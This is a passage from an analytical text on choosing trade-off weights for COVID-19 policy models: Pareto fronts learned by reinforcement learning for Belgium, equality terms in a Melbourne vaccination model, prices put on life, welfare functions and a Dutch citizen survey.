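Most of the systems described so far needed their trade-off weights before training began, whether the weights came from a developer, an expert or a formula. Designers can also postpone the choice by having the program learn many policies, from very strict to very light. Somebody then picks one after seeing the predicted results of each.

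Reymond, Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Pareto Front of Multi-Objective COVID-19 Mitigation Policies Using Reinforcement Learning*, did this for Belgium's exit from its first COVID-19 lockdown. The team included computer scientists, epidemiologists and statisticians, and used an epidemic model that had informed Belgian policy makers in 2020. They published a revised version in a journal under the same title in 2024.

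### Seventeen weeks of work, school and leisure

The SEIR model has extra groups for hospital and intensive-care patients, and it splits the population into ten age groups. The virus spreads between age groups according to contact matrices, tables of how often people of one age meet people of another. Home, work, transport, school, leisure and other places each have their own table.

The simulated epidemic starts on 1 March 2020, and lockdown follows on 14 March. From 4 May, when Belgium began to reopen, until the end of August, the program chooses three numbers between 0 and 1 each week. They are the shares of normal work, school and leisure contacts that it allows:

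allowed contacts = home + p_work × (work + transport) + p_school × school + p_leisure × (leisure + other)

During the lockdown, the three numbers are 0.2, 0 and 0.1. Contacts at home never change, and schools stay shut in July and August because of the summer holidays. Each number applies to everyone, so the program can't reopen primary schools while keeping secondary schools closed.

The program keeps one total for health and one for the burden of restrictions, and never adds them together. The health total counts either infections or hospital admissions, and Reymond and colleagues trained separate networks for each. The burden is the number of contacts people lose compared with normal times.

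### Policies that no weight selects

Without a weight, the program can rank two policies only if one dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy with 20,000 admissions and 500 lost contacts per person dominates a policy with 25,000 admissions and the same number of lost contacts. If one policy has fewer admissions and the other has fewer lost contacts, neither dominates. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Anyone who cares only about these two harms, and always wants less of each, can find their best option on it.

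One way to look for the front is to train with many different weights. *Multi-Objective Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (Wan, Zhang and Song, 2020) did this for six Chinese cities. Each week, each city chooses between no measures, emergency measures and a strict closure. The score adds new infections to lost economic output, which Wan and colleagues estimated from the fall in people's movements since 2019. They multiplied the lost output by weights from about 0.014 to 40, a roughly 3,000-fold range.

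For each weight, their program finds the best policy and simulates its likely range of infections and economic losses. For Beijing on 10 February 2020, the options included one that suppressed the epidemic, one that only slowed it and one that resembled periodic lockdowns. Policy makers would choose an option, carry out its first step, and look at a new set of options a week later. Wan and colleagues call the choice of option "arguably beyond the scope of data-driven methods" and suggest that a committee or the public could discuss the options or vote on them.

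But a weighted sum can miss policies on the front, whatever weights the designer tries. Suppose a country has three policies, with health and social harms scored at (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0). None of them dominates another.

| Policy | Health cost | Social cost | Weighted cost, 30% on health | Weighted cost, 50% on health | Weighted cost, 70% on health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
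| Middle | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Light | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The middle policy has a weighted cost of 6 whatever the weights. The strict policy has a lower weighted cost when health has more than 40% of the weight, and the light policy does when health has less than 60%. At least one of these conditions holds for every possible weight, so the middle policy never has the lowest weighted cost. If its costs were (4, 4), it would have the lowest when health has between 40% and 60% of the weight.

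*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) defines the convex hull as the policies that are optimal for at least one weight. On a graph of the two costs, a straight line from the strict policy to the light one passes through (5, 5). The middle policy is on the front, but it lies on the worse side of this line, so it is not in the convex hull.

There are good reasons to choose the middle policy. Buratto and colleagues, for example, assumed that the cost of a lockdown grows with the square of its intensity. If both harms grow this way, they total 36 + 36 = 72 under the middle policy and 100 under each of the others.

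A dent also makes recommendations unstable. As the weight on health passes 50%, the recommended policy jumps from the lightest to the strictest. The sudden change that Gemignani and colleagues found in their policies for Italy may have had a similar cause.

Tossing a coin between the strict and light policies would not help a government that wanted to avoid both extremes. The average cost would be (5, 5), which dominates (6, 6), and *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) discusses the general result that the front has no dents if policies may include chance. But a country goes through a given epidemic only once, so it would end up with either (0, 10) or (10, 0). Reymond and colleagues also argue that people need to know in advance which measures to expect, and Wan and colleagues doubt that governments could assign restrictions at random.

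*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports the same problem in Deep-Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. Training with 11 different weight settings still left large gaps in a front whose true shape was known. The programs also lost some good solutions they had found earlier in training.

It is less clear how much this matters for epidemics. Reymond and colleagues mainly compare their policies with fixed restrictions, so their results don't show how much of the Belgian front a sweep over weights would have missed. A rough sweep may also be enough for Wan and colleagues, because their cities choose between only three levels each week. In their 2026 review, Liu and colleagues treat the risk of missing good compromises as most serious when the designer has chosen poor weights or measured the harms badly.

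### How the network learns a whole front

Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022) introduced the learning method in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*. Most reinforcement learning programs try to learn which action is best. A Pareto Conditioned Network instead learns which action tends to lead to a given outcome. For Belgium, the training works as follows:

1. The program simulates 200 summers with random restrictions.
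2. For every week of every summer, it records the state of the epidemic, the number of weeks left, the restrictions chosen, and the admissions and lost contacts from that week to the end.
3. A neural network learns to reproduce the restrictions from the rest of the record. Even a summer that went badly is a correct example of how to get that bad outcome.
4. The program asks the network for better outcomes than it has achieved so far, adds some random variation to the restrictions, and simulates ten more summers.
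5. It adds these summers to its records, prunes the records so that they still cover many different combinations of the two harms, and returns to step 3.

Training on the 2022 version took 300,000 simulated weeks, or about 17,600 summers. The original method chooses from a short list of actions, so Reymond and colleagues adapted it to produce the three contact shares.

The decision maker is involved only after training, when they pick an outcome from the learned front and enter it into the network along with the number of weeks in which to reach it. Suppose a minister chooses an outcome of 20,000 admissions and 500 lost contacts per person over 17 weeks. If the first week brings 1,500 admissions and 40 lost contacts per person, the program subtracts them, and the network's target for the remaining 16 weeks becomes 18,500 admissions and 460 lost contacts per person.

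A minister who changes their mind can enter a different outcome without retraining the network, whereas Ohi and colleagues' system needed almost ten days to retrain after a change of weights. The network will still make a recommendation if the minister enters an impossible outcome, such as no admissions and no restrictions, but the method does not guarantee the results of following it.

### Results for the summer of 2020

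Reymond and colleagues compared the learned policies with 100 fixed policies, each of which holds work, school and leisure contacts at one level all summer. They scored each set by its hypervolume, the area of the graph that the set dominates, bounded by a reference point worse than all the policies. The learned policies scored 0.679 and the fixed policies 0.6.

This is 13% more, but the percentage depends on the reference point. In the three-policy example, the strict and light policies together dominate an area of 44 if the reference point is (12, 12), and adding the middle policy raises the area by 16, or 36%. If the reference point is (20, 20), the strict and light policies dominate an area of 300, and the middle policy still adds 16, which is only 5%. Reymond and colleagues note that the measure can be hard to interpret.

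With no restrictions after 4 May, the model predicts almost 150,000 hospital admissions by the end of August. Some learned policies between the extremes led to over 20,000 fewer admissions than fixed policies with the same number of lost contacts. Part of this advantage comes from the learned policies being able to change the restrictions over time. The Belgian government also relaxed or tightened its measures six times between 11 May and 25 July, but the main comparison leaves out its plan.

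In the 2022 version, the program could change all three numbers every week. The journal version limits the number of changes because people find it hard to follow rules that keep changing. With five changes allowed for each of work, school and leisure, the hypervolume was 163.1, on a new scale where the fixed policies score 140.5. With two changes it was 158.4, which keeps about four-fifths of the improvement, and a restaurant owner might gladly give up the rest for a more predictable summer.

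At the strict end of the front, Reymond and colleagues looked at policies under which each person lost 1,000 contacts over the four months, or about eight a day. These policies cut contacts by 72% and led to an average of 3,811 admissions, 2.6% of the number without restrictions. Stricter policies removed many more contacts but prevented few further admissions, and Reymond and colleagues warn that the strictest could have lasting effects on the population.

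The outcomes on the front are slightly too optimistic. The simulated epidemic involves chance, and some of the best runs kept on record were lucky. When Reymond and colleagues ran the chosen policies again, the average shortfall was equivalent to 1,441 extra admissions or 12 extra lost contacts per person. An error of 1,441 admissions would hardly matter to a government that had accepted 80,000, but if the same error applied at the strict end, a government expecting 3,811 would get 38% more.

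### Which lost contacts count

The 2022 version describes lost contacts as a proxy for lost quality of life. The journal version calls them a proxy for "societal burden" and acknowledges that they combine several kinds of harm. In both versions, every counted contact has the same value, whether it is a commuter sitting beside a stranger on the train or a pensioner seeing a friend. A pupil with 20 classmates loses 100 contacts in a week of school closure, compared with one for a widower who loses his only weekly visit.

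The proxy also leaves out income and learning. An accountant who works from home loses contacts but keeps her salary, while a waiter whose restaurant closes loses both. Most of the policies with 1,000 lost contacts per person kept leisure open and closed schools and workplaces. The policy with four changes per measure opened workplaces instead. Many parents and employers would find these plans very different, but they have the same burden total.

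The formula also leaves out some of the lost contacts. For each pair of age groups, i and j, it multiplies the reduction in contacts by the numbers of susceptible people (S) and recovered people (R):

burden = sum of reduction × (Sᵢ × Sⱼ + Rᵢ × Rⱼ)

This formula counts contacts between two susceptible people and between two recovered people, but not between a susceptible person and a recovered one. Suppose that 7% of the population has recovered, everyone else is susceptible, and the two groups mix at random. Pairs of susceptible people then make up 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5% of contacts, and pairs of recovered people make up 0.5%. The formula omits the remaining 13%, which are mixed.

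The gap grows as more people catch the virus and recover.

| Share of population recovered | Share of lost contacts counted |
|---|---|
| 7% | 87% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 40% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% |

The effect on individuals is even more uneven. With 7% recovered, the formula counts 93% of the contacts a susceptible person loses, but only 7% of those a recovered person loses. If a recovered grandfather can't visit his susceptible grandchildren, the lost visits add nothing to the burden.

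Reymond and colleagues say they leave out people who are currently infected because contacts with them can spread the virus, which already affects the health objective. This doesn't explain why pairs of one susceptible and one recovered person are also missing, since recovered people in the model can neither catch the virus nor pass it on. They describe the burden as covering everyone who is uninfected, which would require multiplying (Sᵢ + Rᵢ) by (Sⱼ + Rⱼ) and would include these mixed pairs. The omission therefore looks like a slip, but the journal version prints the same formula.

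If the code follows the printed formula, the error favours policies that let more people catch the virus. The same closure adds 87 points to the burden when 7% of people have recovered, but only 52 when 40% have. Policies in the middle of the front, which combine some restrictions with many infections, would look less burdensome than they are. A minister couldn't correct for this by choosing a different point, because the burdens plotted on the graph would be wrong.

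### Infections, admissions and the last day of August

The choice between infections and admissions makes little difference to the overall quality of the front. Networks trained on infections did almost as well on admissions as networks trained on admissions. But the choice does affect which places stay open. At a similar burden, policies trained on infections were about 16% more permissive for schools, 5% more for work, and 4% less for leisure.

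Reymond and colleagues also report that training on infections restricts people over 60 less and people between 20 and 60 more. This is hard to reconcile with the percentages, since looser rules at work should mainly benefit people of working age. One of the two comparisons may be reversed. Whichever is right, this seemingly technical choice would shift restrictions from one generation to another.

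Reymond and colleagues found that some policies trained on admissions lifted restrictions before the epidemic was over. Infections rose quickly in the last weeks of August, but admissions had only begun to rise when the simulation stopped. Total admissions therefore stayed low, as a decision maker might have asked, even though a new wave had started.

This is possible because patients are admitted about two weeks after infection. If infections double every week, three-quarters of all infections in a growing wave occur in its last two weeks. Those infected then who need hospital care would be admitted in September, when the program no longer counts them.

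The networks had also learned policies with a similar number of admissions and a similar burden that didn't end in a new wave. The two kinds of policy are almost next to each other on the front, so a minister who saw only the front couldn't tell them apart. Reymond and colleagues conclude that experts need to interpret such systems carefully. The main text of the journal version no longer describes this result.

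Colas and colleagues recommend hiding the date from the program, but this doesn't suit a Pareto Conditioned Network, which takes the number of weeks left as an input. The designers could instead solve the problem by running each simulation into October while still asking for a plan only to the end of August, or by making infections on the last day a third objective, so that policies that leave a growing epidemic behind score worse than those that don't. The longer simulation would also test one of the designers' more favourable findings, that the strictest policy begins to relax work and leisure at the end of July. They attribute this to the epidemic having mostly faded out, which is plausible, but it could also happen because the program doesn't count infections after August.

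### Who decides what is on the front

Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé say that a front, once learned, doesn't depend on the decision maker's preferences. This is true of preferences between the objectives on the graph. A cautious minister and a permissive one can use the same Belgian front, and neither has to accept trade-off weights that a developer chose.

The minister still accepts an exchange rate between lost contacts and hospital admissions by choosing a policy, but can see what it involves. Moving from no restrictions to the policies with 1,000 lost contacts per person avoids about 143,000 admissions. Belgium has about 11.5 million people, so that is roughly 80,000 lost contacts for each avoided admission. Few people could say in advance whether that is too many. It is easier to judge two complete plans for the summer, including how many hospital admissions to expect and how many friends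 and colleagues each person would still see.

The front depends on which objectives the designers chose, because it leaves out any policy that is worse than another on one objective and no better on the rest, whatever its other merits. Suppose two policies both lead to 20,000 admissions. Each person loses 600 contacts under the first, which closes schools until the holidays, and 620 under the second, which keeps them open. The first dominates the second, so a front based on admissions and lost contacts leaves out the plan with open schools, which an education minister might have chosen.

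A missing policy can be harder to notice than a bad weight. Anyone who reads Khadilkar and colleagues' formula can object that it weights a death only 2.5 times as heavily as an infection. But a graph of policies doesn't show which ones were left out, so the remaining options look like the only ones possible.

An objective can also contain a weight of its own. Chen and Zilka (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*, trained a Pareto Conditioned Network on a simulated epidemic with three objectives: infections, deaths and economic impact. They define the economic impact of each day as

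closure level + 5 × quarantine level × infected people / susceptible people

Both levels run from 0 to 10. The factor of 5 gives closures and quarantine the same economic impact when there is one infected person for every five susceptible people. Chen and Zilka chose this point because by then most people would have met somebody infectious and would have to quarantine. Their simulations start with about 1.5% of people infected, when the formula gives the strictest quarantine a smaller economic impact than the mildest closure. A minister can choose between infections and economic impact, but has no control over how the formula weighs closures against quarantine.

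Vaccination doesn't appear in the formula, so it adds nothing to the economic impact. Yet when the economy has priority, the network that Chen and Zilka trained uses no measures, not even vaccination. A policy of vaccination alone would have the same economic impact and fewer infections, so by the printed formula it dominates the one they present as optimal. A set of learned policies only approximates the true front, and the decision maker has to trust that the program didn't miss a better policy.

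Whoever presents the options influences the choice too. Chen and Zilka present three strategies, which prioritise limiting infections, prioritise the economy, or balance the two. They define "balancing" as using the fewest measures that keep infections below their starting level. Others might call that strict, or lax if the starting level was already high, but a minister who wants to appear reasonable will probably be drawn to the option called "balancing".

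The 2022 Belgian study lists 140 policies from least to most restrictive. The last 81 all begin by continuing the lockdown and differ mainly in when and how fast they relax it, so the policy in the middle of the list begins with a continued lockdown. These 81 policies cover the range from 0 to about 40,000 admissions, little more than a quarter of the full range. If the policies were spaced evenly by admissions, the middle one would have about 75,000 admissions and far lighter rules.

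Adding more objectives would prevent some of these problems. If lost school contacts were a separate objective, the plan with open schools would stay on the front. But the front grows with each objective, and Reymond and colleagues point out that their method of reading it from a graph of two harms doesn't work for more than two. A minister who has to compare thousands of policies on six objectives will need somebody to draw up a shortlist, and that person will have to decide which differences matter.

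A front is still an improvement on a single policy with a hidden weight. Designers choose the objectives, proxies and horizon in both cases, but with a weighted sum they also choose the exchange rate between objectives. Designers of a front could reduce their remaining influence by asking the decision maker which harms to separate before training begins. They could also show policies that fall slightly short of the front, with the school days and wages lost under each. If shown the option, a government might well accept 20 more lost contacts per person to keep schools open.

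## Weights drawn from ethical principles and from prices put on life

A minister choosing from a range of policies needs a reason to pick one. Moral philosophy and economics provide some principles in advance, such as that harm should fall equally on everyone, or that the state should spend up to a fixed sum to prevent a death. A designer can write such a principle into the objective and use it to set the trade-off weights.

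### Equality as a term in the score

Zarebski, Tellioglu and colleagues (2025), in *Including frameworks of public health ethics in computational modelling of infectious disease*, did this for vaccination instead of restrictions. One of them, Cameron Zachreson, had also co-written the article that calls objective functions a bridge between epidemic models and ethics. They simulated COVID-19 in Melbourne, with 4,395,000 people under 70 and 605,000 aged 70 or over. In the model, the government vaccinates some share of each group before the outbreak starts. The vaccine prevents infection in 53% of the people who get it and makes illness milder in the rest.

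Zarebski and colleagues measure all harm in days spent in hospital.

| Expected hospital days | Under 70 | 70 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Per 1,000 infections without vaccination | 2.5 | 79 |
| Per 1,000 vaccinations, from side effects | 0.34 | 0.11 |

An infection therefore does about 31 times as much harm to an older person as to a younger one. A vaccination does three times as much harm to a younger person, mainly because of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that is a rare side effect in young men.

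The score adds up three quantities: the total number of hospital days, the inequality of the infection burden and the inequality of the harm from vaccines. For both kinds of inequality the formula is

inequality = |younger group's days − its equal share| + |older group's days − its equal share|

where a group's equal share is what it would bear if every resident bore the same. In an invented town of 900 younger and 100 older people, suppose that infections cause 300 hospital days among the younger group and 700 among the older. The equal shares are 900 and 100, so the inequality is 600 + 600 = 1,200.

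Zarebski and colleagues rescale each quantity to run from 0 to 1 and combine them:

loss = (1 − w₁ − w₂) × total burden + w₁ × infection inequality + w₂ × vaccine inequality

They call each choice of w₁ and w₂ an "ethical framework". For weights from 0 to 1, they searched a grid of vaccination rates for the strategy with the lowest loss.

When each early case infected 3.4 others, the best strategy was to vaccinate everyone, whether nearly all the weight was on the total burden or on infection equality. But once the weight on equal vaccine harm passed about 0.1, it was best to vaccinate only about 30% of people under 70, because their risk of side effects was three times that of older people. This spared the younger group about 1,000 hospital days of side effects, but total hospital days rose because more people of all ages caught the virus.

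The rescaling gives vaccine inequality a large influence even at a weight of 0.1. Under the printed settings, vaccine inequality can never exceed about 364 hospital days, while the total burden varies by tens of thousands of days between strategies. At equal weights, one day of vaccine inequality therefore counts as much as roughly 100 days in hospital. With weights of 0.1 on inequality and 0.9 on burden, it still counts as much as ten or more.

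Making infections more equal conflicted with reducing the total burden only when equality had more than 95% of the weight, and only for the more and less transmissible viruses. If each case infected nine others, the best strategy under that weighting was to vaccinate nobody under 70, which narrows the gap by making younger people sicker. If each case infected 1.5 others, the best strategy was to vaccinate more younger people than was necessary to prevent a large epidemic, because this protected older people whose own vaccine had failed.

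Zarebski and colleagues attribute the general agreement to indirect protection, since vaccinating the young also protects the old. Their measure of inequality also contributes to the agreement, because almost anything that reduces the total burden reduces measured inequality too. If the burden on both groups in the invented town halved, the inequality would fall from 1,200 to 600, even though the older group would still bear 70% of the harm. A measure based on the ratio between the groups might have shown more conflict.

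The agreement was also weaker when vaccines were scarce. In a preprint, Zarebski and colleagues limited the supply to a million doses. The best strategy vaccinated everyone over 70 and left about 395,000 doses unused when infection equality had more than about 80% of the weight. When equal vaccine harm had half the weight, the best strategy shifted some doses from older people to younger people, who needed them less.

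A rule that values equality for its own sake can rank an outcome above another even though it is worse for some people and better for nobody, a problem philosophers call levelling down. Zarebski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure permits this, and mention a stricter idea of justice that seeks equality only among options with the same total benefit. They drew the terms of their formula from ethical principles, but not the weights on those terms, and they say that recommending particular weights is beyond the scope of their method.

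### Prices for lives and years

Economists do have numbers. The most common is the value of a statistical life, which Adler, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *How to Balance Lives and Livelihoods in a Pandemic*, describe along with its main rivals. It is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their own risk of dying:

value of a statistical life = amount a person would pay ÷ reduction in the risk of death

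If someone would pay at most $1,000 a year to cut their annual risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, the implied value of a statistical life is $1 million. A thousand such people would together pay $1 million for a measure that should save one of them. This doesn't mean any of them would accept $1 million in return for certain death.

Two related measures account for how long people would live and in what health:

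value of a life year = value of a statistical life ÷ average remaining years of life

quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) = years of life × quality of each year, from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (full health)

The choice of measure determines who gets priority. The Economics Observatory's *Safety from infection* explains that counting lives saved treats everyone's life as equally valuable, counting life-years favours the young, and counting quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) also favours the healthy. To use QALYs in a cost-benefit analysis, an analyst multiplies them by a price per QALY.

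Adler and colleagues give typical American figures of about $10 million for a statistical life and a little over $300,000 for a life year. For a country with an average income of $10,000, the same approach suggests $1.65 million and $50,000. The World Health Organization has suggested that a quality-adjusted life year is good value at up to one year's average income and may be worth up to three, or $10,000 to $30,000 in the same country. The values placed on a healthy year can therefore differ fivefold between the two sources.

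Economists estimate these prices partly from the extra pay people get for dangerous work. The LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, objects that "essential" workers in 2020 took growing risks for little or no extra pay because they had few other options. Economists studying their wages would conclude that these workers placed a low value on their own lives. The Regulatory Review's *COVID VSLs and the Undervaluation of Pandemic Risk* (2020) accepts the usual figures as a starting point but argues that they are too low for COVID-19, because the studies behind them were not designed for this type of risk.

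### Counting wellbeing instead of money

Cost-benefit analysis treats a dollar as equally important whoever loses it. A social welfare function instead estimates each person's wellbeing over a lifetime, from things like income, health and length of life, and adds up the results. Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021), in *Fair innings?*, set out the two main kinds:

utilitarian welfare = sum of everyone's wellbeing

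prioritarian welfare = sum of g(everyone's wellbeing)

The function g rises more slowly as wellbeing increases, so an improvement counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. A common choice is g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), where w is a person's wellbeing and γ is the degree of priority (at γ = 1 the formula becomes a logarithm). With γ at 2, a small gain for one person counts four times as much as the same gain for someone with twice their wellbeing. Unlike the equality measure in the Melbourne model, this function never gives a better score when someone becomes worse off and nobody gains.

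Utilitarianism also favours the poor to some extent, because an extra dollar usually adds more to their wellbeing. It doesn't favour a badly off person over a well-off one if the gain in wellbeing is the same.

The methods can disagree about a hypothetical lockdown that prevents 1,000 deaths among older people, who would each live ten more years at a quality of 0.8, and costs a million low-paid younger workers $2,200 each. In this example, a statistical life is valued at $10 million and the average resident has 40 years left, so a life year is worth $250,000. A QALY is priced the same.

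In the welfare functions, a healthy year is worth one point of wellbeing. Losing $1,000 lowers an average earner's wellbeing by 0.004 points and a low-paid worker's by twice that. The prioritarian function multiplies the low-paid workers' points by 1.5, on the assumption that they are worse off over their whole lives.

| Method | Benefit | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | $10 billion | $2.2 billion | Passes |
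| Value of a life year | $2.5 billion | $2.2 billion | Passes |
| QALYs | $2 billion | $2.2 billion | Fails |
| Utilitarian | 8,000 points | 17,600 points | Fails |
| Prioritarian | 8,000 points | 26,400 points | Fails |

The result also depends on who pays. If the government fully compensates the workers by taxing high earners, who lose only 0.001 points per $1,000, the utilitarian loss falls to 2,200 points. The lockdown then passes easily, although it still costs $2.2 billion.

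### How the price changes the verdict

Ferranna, Sevilla and Bloom (2021), in *Addressing the COVID-19 Pandemic*, made a similar comparison for the United States, asking how much economic output the country should be willing to lose to prevent every COVID-19 death for a year, until a vaccine arrived. They assumed that without any control, 70% of people would catch the virus and 0.67% of the population would die, with higher death rates among the poor. The table shows the largest acceptable loss as a share of gross domestic product (GDP) when people under 65 bear the whole cost.

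| Who loses most, relative to income | Cost-benefit analysis | Utilitarian | Prioritarian (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poor | 36.8% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Everyone equally | 36.8% | 26.4% | 21.3% |
| The rich | 36.8% | 40.9% | 40.0% |

The cost-benefit figure is the same in each row because it doesn't depend on who pays. It does change with the incomes of those who die. When Ferranna and colleagues assumed that death rates didn't depend on income, the acceptable loss rose to 44.7%, because more of the lives saved belonged to rich people, who can pay more for safety. In their main case, an older person in the poorest fifth would pay about $6,200 to remove a 5% risk of death, and one in the richest fifth about $119,000 to remove a 1.6% risk. Per unit of risk, the richer person's life counts almost 60 times as much. Analysts usually avoid this by using one average price for everyone.

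With GDP at about $65,000 per person, the 36.8% works out at roughly $3.6 million per death prevented. The result moves in proportion to the price:

largest acceptable loss = 0.67% × price per death ÷ GDP per person

If each death is valued at $1 million, the country should accept a loss of about 10% of GDP, and at $3 million about 31%. At the usual $10 million, it should accept a loss of 103%, more than it produces in a year. But the usual price is based on small risks and can't simply be scaled up to large ones. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death can't necessarily pay $500,000 to avoid a 5% risk.

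Much of the disagreement between published studies also comes from the price they put on each death. *Risk-Aversion Sets Life Value*, a blog post by an author of one of these studies, reports that many others found larger benefits from containment, mainly because they set that price higher.

All the methods favour control if it is cheap enough. A policy that cost 8% of GDP would pass in every row of the table, while one that cost 20%, with the poor bearing the cost, would pass only under cost-benefit analysis. Ferranna and colleagues expect actual costs to fall below the limits, so they think doing nothing is unlikely to be the best option. However, they assume that an uncontrolled epidemic causes no economic loss, which makes control look worse, and that people don't protect themselves by staying at home, which makes it look better.

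They also compare control only with doing nothing, which doesn't help a government choose between kinds of lockdown. In their 2023 chapter, Adler and colleagues simulated repeated American lockdowns over two years. Lockdowns started when COVID-19 patients filled 30% of intensive-care capacity under a strict rule, or 70% under a lax one. Each lockdown cut contacts by 50% to 90%.

The strict rule with the tightest lockdowns gave the highest welfare, and a conventional cost-benefit analysis ranked the policies in much the same way. These results hardly changed when Adler and colleagues raised the priority for the worse off from 2 to 10, which gives a person with half as much wellbeing as another about 1,000 times the weight. Moving from a middling policy to the strictest one benefited every age and income group on average, so the choice of ethical principle made little difference. Moving from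 a lenient policy to the middling one, however, hurt younger and poorer groups.

The ranking was less stable for a virus like the Omicron variant, which spreads faster but kills a smaller share of those infected. Tight lockdowns still did best, but the strict trigger no longer clearly beat the lax one, especially when the worse off were given high priority. The model held each rule constant for two years and assumed the government knew how the virus behaved.

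### Whether the old or the young are worse off

A designer who gives priority to the worse off has to decide who counts as worse off. In *Fair innings?*, Adler and colleagues discuss a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old who would each gain ten healthy years from the only available dose of a drug. Counting QALYs gives them equal priority. A prioritarian function favours the 20-year-old, who has lived far fewer years, even if both have the same income. This is the "fair innings" argument, that everyone should get a chance at a reasonably long life before others get extra years.

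Economic growth can weaken that conclusion. The model of Ferranna and colleagues leaves out income growth over a lifetime, so older people generally look better off because they have already lived longer. The 2023 chapter includes growth, which makes many older people look worse off because they spent much of their lives in a poorer country. Saving them then becomes more valuable. Two designers with the same principle and the same γ could therefore give older people different weights if only one of them included past growth in American incomes.

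Giving strong priority to the worse off can even count against saving lives. Some people die young from other causes during a pandemic, after losing income to a lockdown that did not benefit them. Over their whole lives, they are among the worst off, though few people who call for protecting the vulnerable have them in mind. A social welfare function that gives most priority to this group will weigh against an expensive lockdown, as it did in Ferranna and colleagues' results.

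### Whether such principles should set the weights

The best argument for using published principles is that other people can check them. EpidemiOptim's formula valued a death at about €15,400 with its slider in the middle. If its developers had had to state that price next to the figure their government uses for road safety, they would probably have noticed the gap. Using the same price across policies also helps a state avoid spending a large sum to prevent one death from a virus while refusing to spend a small one to prevent a death on the roads.

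Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020) argue more directly for one principle in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*. They argue that a pandemic overwhelms any attempt to treat everybody equally, and that failing to consider consequences could lead to a massive loss of life that governments could have prevented. This is a strong argument for counting consequences, but it helps less with the lockdown in the invented example, where the methods all count consequences and still give different results.

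Defenders can reply that disagreement between the methods gives a government useful information that a single weight on "the economy" would not. If a policy passes under every method, the government can adopt it without settling a philosophical dispute. If it passes only when the rich pay, the government knows that it should arrange compensation before closing anything.

Another objection is that the formulas leave out harms that involve no loss of money or years of life, such as being forbidden to visit a dying parent. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends cost-benefit analysis but says that the loss of liberties without a market price is probably large. Analysts could try to price these liberties, for example by surveying people about what they would accept. But some people object to how a government imposes a rule, for instance without consulting parliament, and that objection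 stands however good the outcome is. Zarebski and colleagues say that their loss function covers only outcomes and can't determine whether coercion is justified.

In *Ethical Issues in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, Persad notes that a right that permits no trade-offs is also hard to represent in an economic evaluation, although methods exist for including unequal effects. One practical response is to use the law to rule out certain restrictions first, then use the formula to rank only the remaining policies. This protects such rights, but it doesn't help with liberties that a government may limit for a good enough reason, which probably include most of those at stake in a lockdown.

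*Why ethical frameworks fail to deliver in a pandemic* argues that no written framework can reliably guide public-health decisions during an emergency. Its authors had once valued such frameworks but changed their minds as COVID-19 developed. Their criticism applies most strongly to lists of values such as fairness and solidarity, which officials have to interpret under pressure. A price per QALY at least gives officials an answer during the emergency, though possibly a bad one if nobody foresaw the situation.

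Someone also has to choose the principle, the price and the value of γ. Harvard and Winsberg's *'Managing values' in health economics modelling* reviews rival proposals for whose values should guide such choices. The candidates include scientists, philosophers, the public and the people who use the models. Whoever chooses, doing so before an epidemic has an advantage. A parliament that adopts a price per QALY at that stage doesn't yet know which industries will have to close, so it is harder for anyone to pick the price that produces the lockdown they already want.

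## Weights asked of citizens in the Netherlands

A government can also ask the people who will live under the restrictions for the trade-off weights. Dutch researchers asked citizens twice in the spring of 2020, when schools, bars and restaurants had been shut since mid-March. On 21 April, Prime Minister Mark Rutte spoke of "diabolical dilemmas" at a press conference that almost half the population watched.

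### Nine choices between two strategies

Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter (2020) surveyed the public about those dilemmas the next day, as they describe in *Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19*. They received 1,009 usable responses from an online panel. The sample matched the adult population in age and gender, but 46% of respondents had a higher education, compared with 32% of the population.

They used a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between two options and researchers infer how much each feature matters to them. This avoids asking people directly how many cases of depression they would accept to prevent a death, which few can answer reliably. Each respondent chose nine times between two strategies for leaving the lockdown. The descriptions listed seven effects of each strategy but not which places would reopen.

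| Effect | Range shown | Estimated weight | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 8,000 to 18,500 | −0.572 per 10,000 | |
| People with lasting physical injuries | 30,000 to 180,000 | −0.588 per 100,000 | 10 per death |
| People with lasting mental injuries | 20,000 to 200,000 | −0.382 per 100,000 | 15 per death |
| Children with a lasting educational disadvantage | 10,000 to 250,000 | −0.308 per 100,000 | 18 per death |
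| Households losing over 15% of income for over three years | 400,000 to 1.3 million | −0.729 per million | 77 per death |
| One-off tax per household | €1,000 to €5,500 | −0.196 per €1,000 | €2,912 per 10,000 deaths |
| Work pressure in health care | Four levels | −0.206 per level | One level equals 3,636 deaths |

The weights come from a model of how people choose. It assumes that each strategy has a utility, or degree of attractiveness:

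utility = V + chance, where V = w₁ × deaths + w₂ × physical injuries + …

The chance term covers whatever the researchers can't observe, such as a respondent's mood. Under a standard assumption about chance, the probability of choosing strategy A over strategy B is

P(A) = e^(V of A) / (e^(V of A) + e^(V of B))

This is the logit model, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used to simulate raters' choices from a known reward. Chorus and colleagues instead used it to find the weights that made the roughly 9,000 recorded choices most probable.

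The exchange rate between deaths and mental injuries is the ratio of their weights:

(0.572 / 10,000) ÷ (0.382 / 100,000) = 0.0000572 ÷ 0.00000382 ≈ 15

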